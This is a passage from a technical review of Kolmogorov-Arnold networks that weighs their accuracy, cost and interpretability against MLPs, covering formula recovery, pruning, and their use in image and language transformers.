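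The new version adds nodes that multiply their inputs. An ordinary KAN layer computes a list of sums. The new version uses some of these sums directly as nodes and multiplies others in pairs. The multiplication has no parameters, so the penalties and pruning work as before. When trained on the function xy, the new network used one multiplication node, and all its curves were straight lines. A multiplication node with straight-line inputs is a bilinear neuron, so in this case the KAN and bilinear designs are the same.

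Later work has kept the multiplication nodes. *SINDy-KANs* (2026), which uses KANs to find equations for systems that change over time, includes them because they are simpler to interpret than sums of squares. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) addresses a different step by adding gates that are trained to select which parts of the network to keep.

*KAN 2.0* also provides ways to put existing knowledge into a network. A compiler turns a known formula into a KAN, which users can then enlarge and train on data to find what the formula misses. The compiler converted all 120 Feynman equations the researchers tried. Users can also add helpful quantities as inputs. For the mass of a moving object in relativity, this reduced the network from five edges to two with one random starting point and to three with another.

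The method for judging which inputs matter also changed. The first paper used the size of each edge function, which can mislead because an edge may have a large output but lead to a node that hardly affects the result. The new score takes later layers into account.

The follow-up calls the first paper's idea of interpretability "somewhat narrow" because it nearly always meant extracting a formula. In biology and chemistry, a short formula may not exist, but it can still be useful to learn which variables matter or that two groups of variables act independently.

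### Explaining data or explaining a network

Even this broader idea is about understanding the data. A scientist who recovers a formula with a KAN can then throw the network away. The inputs are quantities the scientist already understands, such as a velocity, and the scientist hopes the formula describes something outside the network.

Research on SoLU and bilinear layers aimed to understand the network itself. A language model's computation is interesting because people use the model, even if the computation doesn't correspond to any law of nature. An analyst has to explain what this particular network does, including its mistakes, and can't replace it with a simpler one that fits the data equally well.

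The evidence in the 2024 paper concerns the first aim. Liu and colleagues do place KANs within mechanistic interpretability, in an "active" branch that designs networks to be readable, and cite SoLU as an earlier example. They mention replacing the MLP layers of transformers with KANs only as an idea for future work.

The toy KANs were readable because they were small and because their targets had short formulas, which allowed pruning to reduce the networks to a few edges. A KAN in a transformer would lack both advantages. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, a KAN with the same shape as one MLP layer would have about 2.1 million edge functions, and looking at each for one second would take 24 days. There is also no reason to expect a short formula for the next word of a text.

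Reading a KAN's curves also requires inputs with known meanings. A curve that shows how an output depends on coordinate 37 of the residual stream explains little if nobody knows what that coordinate represents. A KAN layer has a privileged basis because it applies a separate curve to each coordinate, but this doesn't guarantee that each coordinate has a single meaning. Ordinary MLP layers have a privileged basis too, and most neurons in language models are still polysemantic.

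## Testing Kolmogorov–Arnold networks on accuracy and formula recovery

Liu and colleagues mostly tested KANs on small problems from mathematics and physics, and the MLPs they used for comparison often had a different number of parameters or amount of training time. Other researchers have since compared the two designs with equal budgets and examined whether the formulas extracted from KANs are reliable.

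### Comparisons with equal budgets

Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, compared KANs and MLPs with equal numbers of parameters and, separately, with equal numbers of arithmetic operations. The two tests differ because evaluating a curve takes far more arithmetic than multiplying by a weight. By their formulas, a KAN connection with cubic splines and a grid size of 5 has 11 parameters and needs about 262 operations, while an MLP connection has one parameter and needs two operations. A KAN limited to the same number of operations as an MLP can therefore have less than a hundredth as many connections.

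They varied the width and depth of both networks, and the grid size and spline type of the KANs, then compared the best results at each budget:

| Tasks | Result |
|---|---|
| 8 general machine learning datasets | MLP ahead on 6, KAN on 1, about equal on 1 |
| 8 image datasets | MLP ahead on all 8 |
| 2 audio datasets | MLP ahead on both |
| 2 text datasets | MLP ahead on 1, no clear winner on the other |
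| 8 formulas, equal parameters | KAN ahead on 7 |
| 8 formulas, equal computation | KAN ahead on 2, MLP on 1, about equal on 5 |

KANs were clearly better than MLPs only at fitting formulas, and most of that advantage disappeared when both used the same amount of computation. On the text dataset where the result was unclear, the KAN seemed better when the two had equal numbers of parameters, and the MLP seemed better when they used equal computation.

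The comparison has some weaknesses. Most training runs lasted only 20 passes through the data, and the networks in the main tests had at most two hidden layers, except in the formula tests. On the general, audio and text datasets, the MLPs had normalization layers and the KANs did not, although Yu and colleagues tried wider spline ranges to compensate. Still, MLPs won on every image dataset, where neither network had normalization layers. The pattern also largely held in an extra test on four datasets with a different optimizer and up to five hidden layers.

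The original KAN paper also claimed that KANs forget less than MLPs when they learn several tasks in a row. Its test used one-variable functions, and each new task was a shifted copy of the last. Yu and colleagues instead trained networks on three groups of MNIST digits, one group after another. At 0.4 million parameters, the KAN finished with 95% accuracy on the last group and 0% on both earlier ones. The MLP finished with 88% on the last group and 74% and 65% on the others.

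The two tests probably gave different results because training changes a spline only near the training inputs. Training on a new stretch of the number line therefore doesn't change the rest of the curve. But pixel brightness covers the same range in every group of digits, so training on each new group changes the same parts of the curves.

### Where the advantage on formulas comes from

KAN and MLP layers both apply nonlinear functions and add up the results. To find out which of their differences matters, Yu and colleagues gave MLPs learned B-spline activation functions. These MLPs matched or beat the KANs on all eight formulas. On the two general datasets where ordinary MLPs had not been ahead, B-splines brought the MLPs about level with the KANs. B-splines improved the MLPs only a little on images.

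Giving every connection its own curve, rather than using just one per input or output, made no significant difference in the tests on general and image datasets. The advantage therefore seems to come from learned, smooth curves, which suit formulas made of smooth functions, rather than from the KAN's layout.

Someone who only wants accuracy can put learned curves on the nodes of an MLP and keep its weight matrices. Liu and colleagues found such networks much harder to read than KANs, so readability is the main remaining reason to put a curve on every connection.

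In the latest version of their critical review, *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Hou, Ji and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude that KANs beat MLPs only at symbolic regression and are 1.36 to 100 times slower. The review summarizes other researchers' experiments, so it does not independently confirm their results. It also lists some successes outside mathematics, such as a KAN-based network for outlining structures in medical images.

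Hou and colleagues attribute the pattern to a mismatch between smooth B-splines and the sharp edges in photographs. This is not convincing for a KAN that takes pixels as inputs, because each first-layer curve is a function of one pixel's brightness. An edge is a jump in brightness between neighboring pixels, and a smooth curve for each pixel can represent that easily.

A newer comparison shows that KANs can still greatly outperform MLPs on some scientific problems. In *Symbolic—KAN*, Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026) trained several networks, including an MLP and a KAN with polynomial edge functions, to solve a reaction–diffusion equation, which describes how a substance spreads and reacts. Based on the reported layer sizes, both had 144 weights between successive hidden layers. For positions from −2 to 2, the KAN's relative error was 0.0008 and the MLP's was 0.15. For positions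 from −4 to 4, both failed, with errors of about 0.21. On the Laplace equation, a somewhat wider MLP had an error of 0.0027, compared with 0.0088 for the KAN.

### Why a recovered formula may not be unique

Liu and colleagues turn a trained KAN into a formula by replacing each curve with the known function that fits it best. The formula is reliable only if the data determine the curves and the curves determine the functions, and either condition can fail.

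Different curves can produce the same output. The scale and offset of the curves that enter a hidden node are arbitrary, which the matching procedure already allows for. Requiring every incoming curve to average zero would fix the offset but not the scale, as *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* (2025) points out. Two other cases are more serious:

- If a node has only one input, the network can divide a function between the curves before and after it in many ways. It can compute x⁴ by squaring x twice, or by passing x through unchanged and then raising it to the fourth power.
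- If two hidden nodes both have straight lines as their outgoing curves, functions can move between them. One node can contain x² + sin(x) and the other −sin(x). The sines cancel, so the output is x², but a person who looks at the curves would see a sine in each.

The paper proves that the curves around a single hidden node are identifiable if at least two of its incoming curves are not constant and its outgoing curve always rises or always falls. But a network with more nodes may learn a different formula for the same function. For example, when x and y are positive, one hidden node can compute xy as exp(log x + log y), and two can compute it as a difference of squares.

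Even when the data determine a curve, several functions may fit it equally well over a narrow range of inputs. Suppose the true function is sin(x), but the data only cover values of x from −1 to 1. A cubic polynomial and a stretched tanh (an S-shaped function on the usual list of candidates) both come very close:

| Function | Largest gap from sin(x) between −1 and 1 | Value at x = 1 | Value at x = 3 |
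|---|---|---|---|
| sin(x) | 0 | 0.841 | 0.141 |
| 0.9975x − 0.1565x³ | 0.0005 | 0.841 | −1.233 |
| 1.284 tanh(0.785x) | 0.003 | 0.842 | 1.261 |

A learned spline can easily have errors larger than these gaps, so which function fits it best may be a matter of chance. The choice hardly affects predictions within the range of the data, but at x = 3 the three functions have very different values. With data over a full wave, from −π to π, even the best cubic would be off by about 0.1, so the right function would be much easier to identify.

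*Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics* (2026) reports that automatic matching identified the right family of functions in all six systems tested, such as "exponential" for eᶻ + c. The chosen functions explained between 90.5% and 98.9% of the variance in the learned curves. In the example above, however, a straight line explains 99.8% of the variance of sin(x). Fits of this quality therefore don't rule out other functions by themselves, though the learned curves may have covered a wide enough range to do so.

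### Choosing each function by its effect on the whole network

Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, describe two problems with matching each curve to a function separately. Several functions often fit a curve about equally well, so a new random starting point or a different grid can change which one is chosen. A function can also fit its own curve well but cause large errors once later curves transform its output.

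Their main remedy judges each function by its effect on the whole network:

1. Pick the most important curve that is still a spline.
2. Replace it with each candidate function in turn, train the whole network briefly, record its error on held-out data, and undo the change.
3. Keep the function that gave the lowest error, then move on to the next curve.

With 25 candidates and 100 training steps for each, this takes 2,500 steps per curve, compared with 200 for each ordinary stage of training. The researchers also tried a version that needs less computation, in which each edge starts as a weighted mixture of all the candidates and training gradually shifts the weight to a few of them.

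They tested these methods on ten equations from Feynman's textbooks. With the settings fixed, they ran each method from three random starting points. These are the mean squared errors on new data, with their standard deviations:

| Equation | Standard matching | Matching in the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| I.12.1 | 107 ± 143 | 0.072 ± 0.022 |
| I.13.4 | 1,310 ± 2,210 | 0.74 ± 0.39 |
| II.34.29a | 0.00072 ± 0.00012 | 0.00064 ± 0.00035 |

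For the first two equations, the standard procedure's error varied enormously between runs. For the third, the two methods did about equally well.

The researchers then varied the network's width, the strength of the penalty and the number of pruning rounds. Choosing functions in the whole network gave the lowest median error on seven of the ten equations, 63% to 99.8% lower than the standard procedure's. On the other three, the best method kept the standard matching but built the curves from Gaussian bumps instead of B-splines. The version that needs less computation was less reliable and had no successful runs on two of the equations at the fixed settings, possibly because pruning removed useful functions too early.

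These results show that the extracted formulas predict more reliably, but not that they are correct. Sovrano and colleagues measured prediction error and inspected the formulas by eye. They did not count exact recoveries, because that would need a rule for deciding when two formulas are equivalent. Their largest improvement was on equation I.12.1, which only multiplies a friction coefficient by a force. The median error fell from 9.49 to 0.021. The networks had multiplication nodes, and a correct formula should bring the error close to zero, so even the improved method probably missed the exact formula in many runs.

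### Removing edges and layers

Matching is also difficult when the network has more layers than the formula needs. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* shows this with sin(x + y²). A standard three-layer KAN fitted the data fairly well, but none of its curves resembled a sine or a square.

The researchers first tried to fix this by putting a gate on each edge. Training adds a penalty for each open gate, so unneeded gates tend to close. A closed gate removes a curve completely, whereas the penalty in the original design only makes unneeded curves small. In the example, the first layer then learned curves that resembled x and y², but the sine was still spread over the other two layers. This happened because those layers form a chain of single-input nodes, in which many pairs of curves give the same result.

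They therefore also made the network's depth learnable. In one version, every layer has its own output, and training selects which one to use. In another, extra connections let information skip layers.

On ten benchmark formulas, gates alone made the networks smaller but less accurate, while gates combined with a choice of depth made them smaller and more accurate than standard KANs. For predicting the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age, the combined method used 64 edges where the standard KAN used 351, with almost the same error (4.87 and 4.91 megapascals). But on a model of an ecosystem with three species, the gated networks lost accuracy, sometimes substantially.

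The errors and sizes are averages over ten random starting points, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can be sensitive to which one is used. These averages show that the networks are reliably smaller, but not how often their curves match the true functions. A network with 64 curves is also still a lot to read.

### Building the functions into the network

Faroughi and colleagues point out that a deep KAN can be as opaque as an MLP when written out as a formula, because it nests so many curves inside one another. Their Symbolic-KAN has no splines. Each unit starts with a mixture of known functions, and training gradually narrows this mixture to one. After that, a unit computes

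A · f(w·h + b) + B

where h contains the outputs of the previous layer, f is the chosen function, and A, B, b and the weights w are learned numbers. The design thus brings back the weight matrices that KANs had removed. It resembles an MLP in which each neuron chooses its activation function from a list.

The method worked well on very simple functions. Trained on x² for inputs between 0 and 5, the network kept one unit that passes x through and one that squares it. For a more complicated combination of sines, cosines and the fraction 1/(1 + x²), the relative error was about 0.8%. The six functions chosen included all three of these types, but also a square, which does not appear as a separate term in the target.

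In the reaction–diffusion experiment, the functions selected depended on the input range. The exact solution was sin³(6x) in both runs, and the networks had 24 units in four layers. When x ran from −2 to 2, 13 units used a sine or cosine, and the others included exponentials and squares. When x ran from −4 to 4, 21 units used a sine or cosine. Faroughi and colleagues interpret the change as the network finding the right functions once the input range covers more of the solution. This is plausible, but it also means that the functions selected on the narrower range were a poor guide to the solution, even though the error there was only 0.06%.

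Neither network is close to a readable formula. By a standard identity,

sin³(6x) = (3 sin(6x) − sin(18x)) / 4

so two sine units would have been enough. The researchers had turned off the removal of unneeded units in this experiment, which partly explains the size of the networks. They interpret the large share of sines and cosines as evidence that the network had found the structure of the solution. However, sums of sines and cosines can approximate almost any smooth curve on a limited range, so their presence alone says little.

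Faroughi and colleagues don't report how often the method finds the right formula or how much its choices vary with the random starting point. They also suggest using the method to find functions worth including in another method's list of candidates, a more modest use that their results support.

### What physicists could read from a trained network

In *KAN We Improve on HEP Classification Tasks*, Erdmann, Mausolf and Späh (2025) tested KANs on a realistic particle physics problem. They simulated collisions at the Large Hadron Collider that produce a Higgs boson together with either a single top quark or a top quark and its antiparticle. The task was to distinguish the two processes using 22 measured quantities, such as the number of jets (sprays of particles) and the directions in which particles fly off.

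Their simplest KAN had a single layer, with one curve for each of the 22 quantities. It added up the curves' outputs and converted the sum into a probability with a sigmoid. If the quantities were independent, the best possible classifier would also add up one number for each quantity, the logarithm of the ratio between how common its value is in the single-top process and in the other process. For example, if a certain number of jets is twice as common in the single-top process, observing that number should double the odds of that process, which adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the logarithm of the odds. The learned curves resembled the log ratios that the researchers calculated from the data, with some differences where quantities were correlated.

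The average size of each curve also showed how much each quantity mattered. The most important were the number of leptons (electrons or muons), the number of jets, and differences in direction along the beam. The angles around the beam hardly mattered, as expected from their distributions. Two standard methods for ranking inputs gave similar results. A physicist could therefore read from this network which measurements it used and which values counted as evidence for each process.

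The single-layer KAN was easier to read but somewhat less accurate, reaching 81.5%, about 1.5 percentage points below deeper KANs. When set to keep 70% of the single-top events, it also kept one in 11.4 of the other events, compared with one in 15.2 for the best KAN. One likely reason is that the single-layer KAN adds up a separate curve for each quantity, so it can't use relationships between quantities. For example, the combined momentum of the two photons from the Higgs boson had almost the same distribution in both processes, but was correlated differently with other quantities.

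The simple interpretation stopped working once the network had a hidden layer. With three hidden nodes, each quantity had three different curves, and these no longer resembled the log ratios. The best KAN had 45 hidden nodes and more than 1,000 curves, which the researchers found difficult to interpret. The best KAN and the best MLP both scored 0.908 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Among very small networks, MLPs did better, and an MLP with 193 parameters performed about as well as a KAN with 556.

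The readable network also depends least on the KAN design. Statisticians have long used models that add up one curve per input, called generalized additive models, and Erdmann and colleagues mention a neural network version from 2021. KANs add the ability to stack such layers, but in this study the curves became hard to interpret once the researchers did so.

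## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks inside language models

The difficulty that Erdmann and colleagues had with a single hidden layer should be worse in a transformer, which stacks many layers. Researchers first put KAN layers into transformers that classify images, and the first problem was getting these models to train.

### Shared curves in image transformers

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer*, replaced the MLP layers of image transformers with ordinary KAN layers and trained the models on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. These transformers process patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 64.9%, although the KAN version had more than twice as many parameters. The medium-sized model's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 62.9%, and the largest KAN version did not converge.

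Their own design replaces the splines with ratios of polynomials:

F(x) = (a₀ + a₁x + … + a₅x⁵) / (1 + |b₁x + … + b₄x⁴|)

The absolute value keeps the denominator from reaching zero. One evaluation takes about 21 arithmetic operations, compared with 204 for a cubic spline with three intervals. The input coordinates form eight groups. All the connections from one group share a curve, and each connection multiplies it by its own weight. The curves begin as copies of the identity function or Swish. With random starting values instead, the smallest model reached only 53.2%.

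With these changes, the three models reached 74.6%, 81.2% and 82.3%. DeiT, a standard transformer whose training settings Yang and Wang mostly followed, reached 72.2%, 79.8% and 81.8%. The advantage therefore shrank from 2.4 points to 0.5 as the models grew. An ordinary MLP with a learned rational activation function achieved about half of the smallest model's gain over GELU. Yang and Wang did not compare their layer with SwiGLU, a stronger baseline than GELU in language models.

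Sharing the curves also changes what there is to read. Since the connections from a group differ only in their weights, the layer computes

y = W · F(x)

The layer applies the curves to the inputs and then multiplies by an ordinary weight matrix. Yang and Wang call it a specialized MLP. Each block has 16 curves, few enough to plot and inspect in a few minutes, but most of the computation again happens in the weight matrices that KANs had removed.

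The design needs only slightly more arithmetic than an MLP, but Raffel and Chen (2025), in *FlashKAT*, found that a training step took 102 to 123 times as long as in a standard model of the same size. Repeating the arithmetic for the curves eight times did not change the time, because the processor spent nearly all of that time waiting for memory. Every patch of every image contributes to the gradients of the same few shared coefficients, and the program had to add these contributions one after another. Raffel and Chen reorganized the additions and made training up to 86.5 times faster, which would still be slower than training the standard model.

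### Inspecting every curve in a language model

In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) examined separately what can be learned from the curves in a language model and whether KAN layers perform as well as MLP layers. Their main model for the first question has six blocks and a residual stream of 384 coordinates. They trained it on GuppyLM, a collection of 60,000 short exchanges with a chatbot that plays a fish.

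In each block, a single KAN layer with 384 inputs and 384 outputs replaces the MLP layer. Each KAN layer has 147,456 edge functions, for a total of 884,736 in the model. The weights define each function explicitly, so the researchers could reconstruct and measure all of them instead of a sample.

They scored each curve by how far it departs from a straight line:

nonlinearity = size of (curve − best straight line) / size of curve

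By this measure, 87.8% of the curves scored above 0.1, the threshold for counting as nonlinear, and the median score was 0.28. Only 0.4% of all curves were practically inactive.

The threshold is low, however. At a score of 0.1, the best straight line leaves 1% of the curve's squared size unexplained, and at the median score it leaves 8%. SiLU, which is part of every edge function from the start, already scores about 0.23 between −1 and 1, so untrained networks would be expected to give nearly the same result. When Alves and Vicente repeated the audit with BabyLM, a collection of about 10 million words of mostly child-directed and transcribed speech, 88.4% of the curves were nonlinear after training and 88.7% in an untrained network. The high share of nonlinear curves comes from the design and is almost no evidence of what the model learned.

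It also doesn't distinguish KANs from MLPs. The researchers took a standard MLP layer, varied one input coordinate at a time while holding the contributions of the others at zero, and plotted each output. The resulting curves had a median score of 0.27. Unlike an MLP layer's output, a KAN layer's output is exactly the sum of its curves, whatever the other inputs are. In an MLP layer, the response to one input changes with the rest, as in the earlier example of "bank" and "river", so these plots describe only the case where the other contributions are zero.

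### What training contributes and what the grid imposes

A long list of learned curves is easier to summarize if the curves follow simple formulas. Alves and Vicente took the 50 most active curves in each layer, 300 in all, and tried to match each with a straight line, a quadratic, a cubic, a sigmoid, a tanh or x · SiLU(x). A match had to explain more than 99% of the curve's variance. They also looked for the four basic shapes whose mixtures best reproduce all the curves in a layer.

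In the main audit, 93.3% of the 300 curves matched a formula, and the four shapes accounted for 99.9% of the variation in every layer. That model had a grid size of 2, the smallest they tested. The picture changed when they trained the same model with larger grids:

| Grid size | Functions combined in each curve | Variation in four shapes, untrained | Variation in four shapes, trained | Active curves that match a formula, trained | Validation loss |
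|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97% | 0.288 |
| 5 | 9 | 91% | 91% | 18.7% | 0.312 |
| 10 | 14 | 65% | 75% | 13.3% | 0.371 |
| 20 | 24 | – | 62% | 1% | 3.02 |

The study gives no untrained figure for grid size 20.

The four shapes reveal little about training at grid size 2. Every curve there is a mixture of the same six functions (five spline bumps and SiLU), so four shapes capture nearly everything whatever the weights are. Training made a visible difference only at grid size 10, where it raised the share they capture from 65% to 75%.

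Training made the most active curves simpler, at least with grid size 2. About 63% of these curves matched a formula in an untrained network, compared with 93–97% after training. On BabyLM, the figures were 64.3% before training and 92.8% after.

The small grid explains much of the rest. With two intervals, a cubic spline is two cubic pieces joined smoothly. Its five bumps can produce any cubic polynomial, which takes four numbers, and only one other independent shape, so a cubic is usually close. Most of the matches were cubics. A grid size of 5 allows four additional shapes, and a grid size of 10 allows nine. The study gives no formula-matching results for untrained networks on these larger grids, so it doesn't show whether training still favors simple curves when the network has more freedom.

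The networks with grid sizes of 2, 5 and 10 reached losses of 0.288, 0.312 and 0.371. Alves and Vicente call these comparable and so rule out poor training as the cause of the drop, but the losses are not very close. All nine designs they compared on GuppyLM lie within 0.012 of each other, which is half the gap between grid sizes 2 and 5. The network with grid size 10 had the highest loss even though it trained for twice as many steps as those designs. Some of the roughness may therefore come from networks that are harder to train. The extra shapes probably matter too, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

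The smallest grid gave this model both the simplest curves and the lowest loss, so there was no reason to choose a larger one. But a cubic can fit a curve over the observed range without being the rule behind it, as the sin(x) example showed earlier. Alves and Vicente present their formulas as approximations rather than discovered laws.

### Removing the weakest curves

The audit can also guide pruning. The researchers ranked all 884,736 curves by activity, which they could compute without running the model on text, and set the weakest to zero. For comparison, they removed whole neurons from a standard MLP model, ranked by how strongly each neuron activates on data. The table shows how much the loss rose:

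| Share removed | KAN, weakest curves | KAN, random curves | MLP, weakest neurons | MLP, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 20% | 0.003 | 0.053 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.198 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| 40% | 0.020 | 0.591 | 0.029 | 0.043 |
| 50% | 0.073 | 1.591 | 0.088 | 0.236 |

The activity score clearly identifies curves the KAN does not need, since removing random curves does far more damage. But the MLP tolerates almost as much pruning, and up to 30%, removing its weakest neurons does about as much damage as removing random ones. The comparison may also favor the KAN slightly, because removing whole neurons is cruder than removing single connections. Removing individual MLP weights would have been a closer match.

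Pruning doesn't make the model small enough to read. After the removal of a quarter of the curves, about 664,000 remain.

### What the replacement costs

To compare performance, Alves and Vicente trained models with about 13.8 million parameters on BabyLM, using ten random seeds for each of four main designs. In two of the designs, groups of connections share curves. One uses the rational functions of Yang and Wang, and the other uses Chebyshev polynomials of degree 3. The main benchmark, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a point of grammar. A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

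| Layer | Validation loss | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 3.770 | 63.03% | 54.11% |
| Shared Chebyshev polynomials | 3.781 | 62.77% | 53.95% |
| Shared rational functions | 3.800 | 63.13% | 54.02% |
| GELU | 3.820 | 62.44% | 54.42% |

The differences in loss are small but consistent across seeds, and they don't carry over to the benchmarks. The rational functions beat GELU by 0.69 points on BLiMP, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but GELU came first on the supplement. On EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world, every model scored at chance level.

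The network whose curves the researchers inspected was a different design, the KAN with a separate spline on every connection. It scored only about 59% on a smaller version of BLiMP, compared with about 63% for the four main designs, and its loss was roughly 0.25 higher. Two related designs did about equally badly. One of them, MLPEdge, puts a tiny neural network on each connection instead of a spline. One version of MLPEdge has as many parameters as the MLP, so a lack of parameters is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The finding that KAN-like layers perform about as well as MLPs therefore applies to designs that have brought back the weight matrix, not to the one that makes every connection a readable curve.

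All the KAN designs were also slower. On a laptop chip, the GuppyLM models took these average times to generate 64 tokens:

| Layer | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| GELU | 309 |
| SwiGLU | 321 |
| Shared rational functions | 381 |
| Shared Chebyshev polynomials | 550 |
| Separate splines, grid size 2 | 613 |

The Chebyshev layer needs less than 1% more arithmetic than the GELU layer, but took about nine times as long when the researchers timed it alone. Automatic code optimization halved its time. Without that optimization, it was still 5.5 times slower than the GELU layer on an Nvidia graphics card.

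Part of this computation depends on the hardware. Khalid, Freire and colleagues point out in *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026) that a cubic spline with 50 intervals has 53 bumps, of which only four are nonzero at any given input. Graphics processors usually compute all 53 because they work best on regular, dense calculations, while specialized chips can compute just the four. Such chips could help with small networks in communications equipment, but developers normally train and run language models on processors built for dense calculations.

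KANs did worse in the larger experiments. On Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, an MLPEdge model with 125 million parameters reached a perplexity of 20.96, compared with 16.58 for an MLP model of nearly the same size. The gap in loss is 0.23, close to the one on BabyLM. The MLPEdge model also took 14.9 hours to train, compared with 13.3 for the MLP model.

Alves and Vicente then trained models with about 286 million parameters on ClimbMix, a broader collection of text, for 2,520 steps. A SwiGLU model reached a loss of 0.846 bits per byte of text, a model with rational functions in four groups reached 0.890, and one with eight groups reached 0.903. The SwiGLU model also processed about 75% more tokens per second. With gentler training settings and twice as many steps, the four-group model improved to 0.862, still worse than the SwiGLU model after 2,520 steps.

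Each of these larger results comes from a single run, and the researchers did not train the SwiGLU model for the longer period. They treat the results as a warning, not proof that KANs can't become competitive. To conclude that, they would want matched runs of at least 10,000 steps, repeated seeds and models of intermediate size.

### From readable curves to circuits

*KAN 2.0* counts KANs as part of mechanistic interpretability because functions of one variable are much easier to interpret than functions of many. This is true of a single curve, but each output coordinate in the audited language model is a sum of 384 curves.

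Each curve takes only one input coordinate, which limits what the layer can compute. Suppose one coordinate represents only negation and another only negative sentiment, the two properties in the circuit that Pearce and colleagues found in a bilinear model. The KAN layer could respond to either, but it could not compute an AND of the two, because negation would change the output by the same amount whatever the sentiment.

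It could do so if a single coordinate contained the sum of the two properties, which would be 0 when neither is present, 1 when one is and 2 when both are. A curve that is 0 at the first two values and 1 at the third would then be an AND gate, but the coordinate would be polysemantic.

Apart from the effect of LayerNorm's division, features in such a layer can therefore interact only if they share a coordinate. If every coordinate had one meaning, the curves would be easy to label, but the layer could not combine features. Adding a second KAN layer to each block would only move the mixing to the hidden nodes, whose outgoing curves would then have mixed inputs. This limit on interactions might also help explain why the designs with a separate function on every connection did worse on BabyLM, though no experiment has isolated its effect.

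An analyst can handle polysemantic coordinates in a bilinear layer by rewriting the interaction matrix in terms of feature directions from a sparse autoencoder. A KAN's curves are tied to the coordinates. If a coordinate contains parts of several features, its curve applies a nonlinear function to their sum, which generally can't be split into a separate curve for each feature. Where a cubic fits the curve well, one could expand it into products of up to three features, much as with a bilinear layer. The good fits at grid size 2 make this conceivable, but they cover only the most active curves, and small errors in hundreds of curves could add up.

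Depth also makes KANs harder to interpret. *A Survey on Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (2024) observes that composing many functions can hide the underlying relationships when the data are complex. It suggests adding SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. People already use both on ordinary networks, so there would be much less reason to choose a KAN if it needed them too.

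Alves and Vicente acknowledge that claims about circuits would need separate interventions. Their pruning test is an intervention, but it only shows that the model as a whole still works without certain curves. To explain a behavior such as subject-verb agreement, researchers would have to find the curves that matter for it, change them and check that the model's choice of verb changes as predicted. Arora and colleagues did this with about 200 neurons in an ordinary language model, so a KAN would have to allow smaller or clearer circuits to be worth using.

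Other work on KANs in language processing has mostly had different aims. *A KAN-based Non-linear Factorization for Embedding Layer Compression* (2026) describes such applications as still scarce, probably because the inputs aren't smooth and KANs are unstable to train. One earlier application used a KAN only as the final classifier on top of existing language models. *Quantum Variational Activation Functions Empower Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), however, presents a quantum-inspired variant as an efficient replacement for the fully connected layers of generative transformers. It cites parameter efficiency and faster convergence, which would not by themselves make a model easier to understand.

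Barez and colleagues call KANs one of the most radical departures from standard networks and see them as an ambitious direction for interpretability. They list formula extraction as the main benefit, but note that KANs take more compute to train than MLPs and that nobody has convincingly demonstrated them at the scale of large language models. They also caution that features, whether researchers extract them afterwards or build them into the design, are units of analysis and do not by themselves explain how a model produces its behavior, a limitation that also applies to KANs' edge functions.
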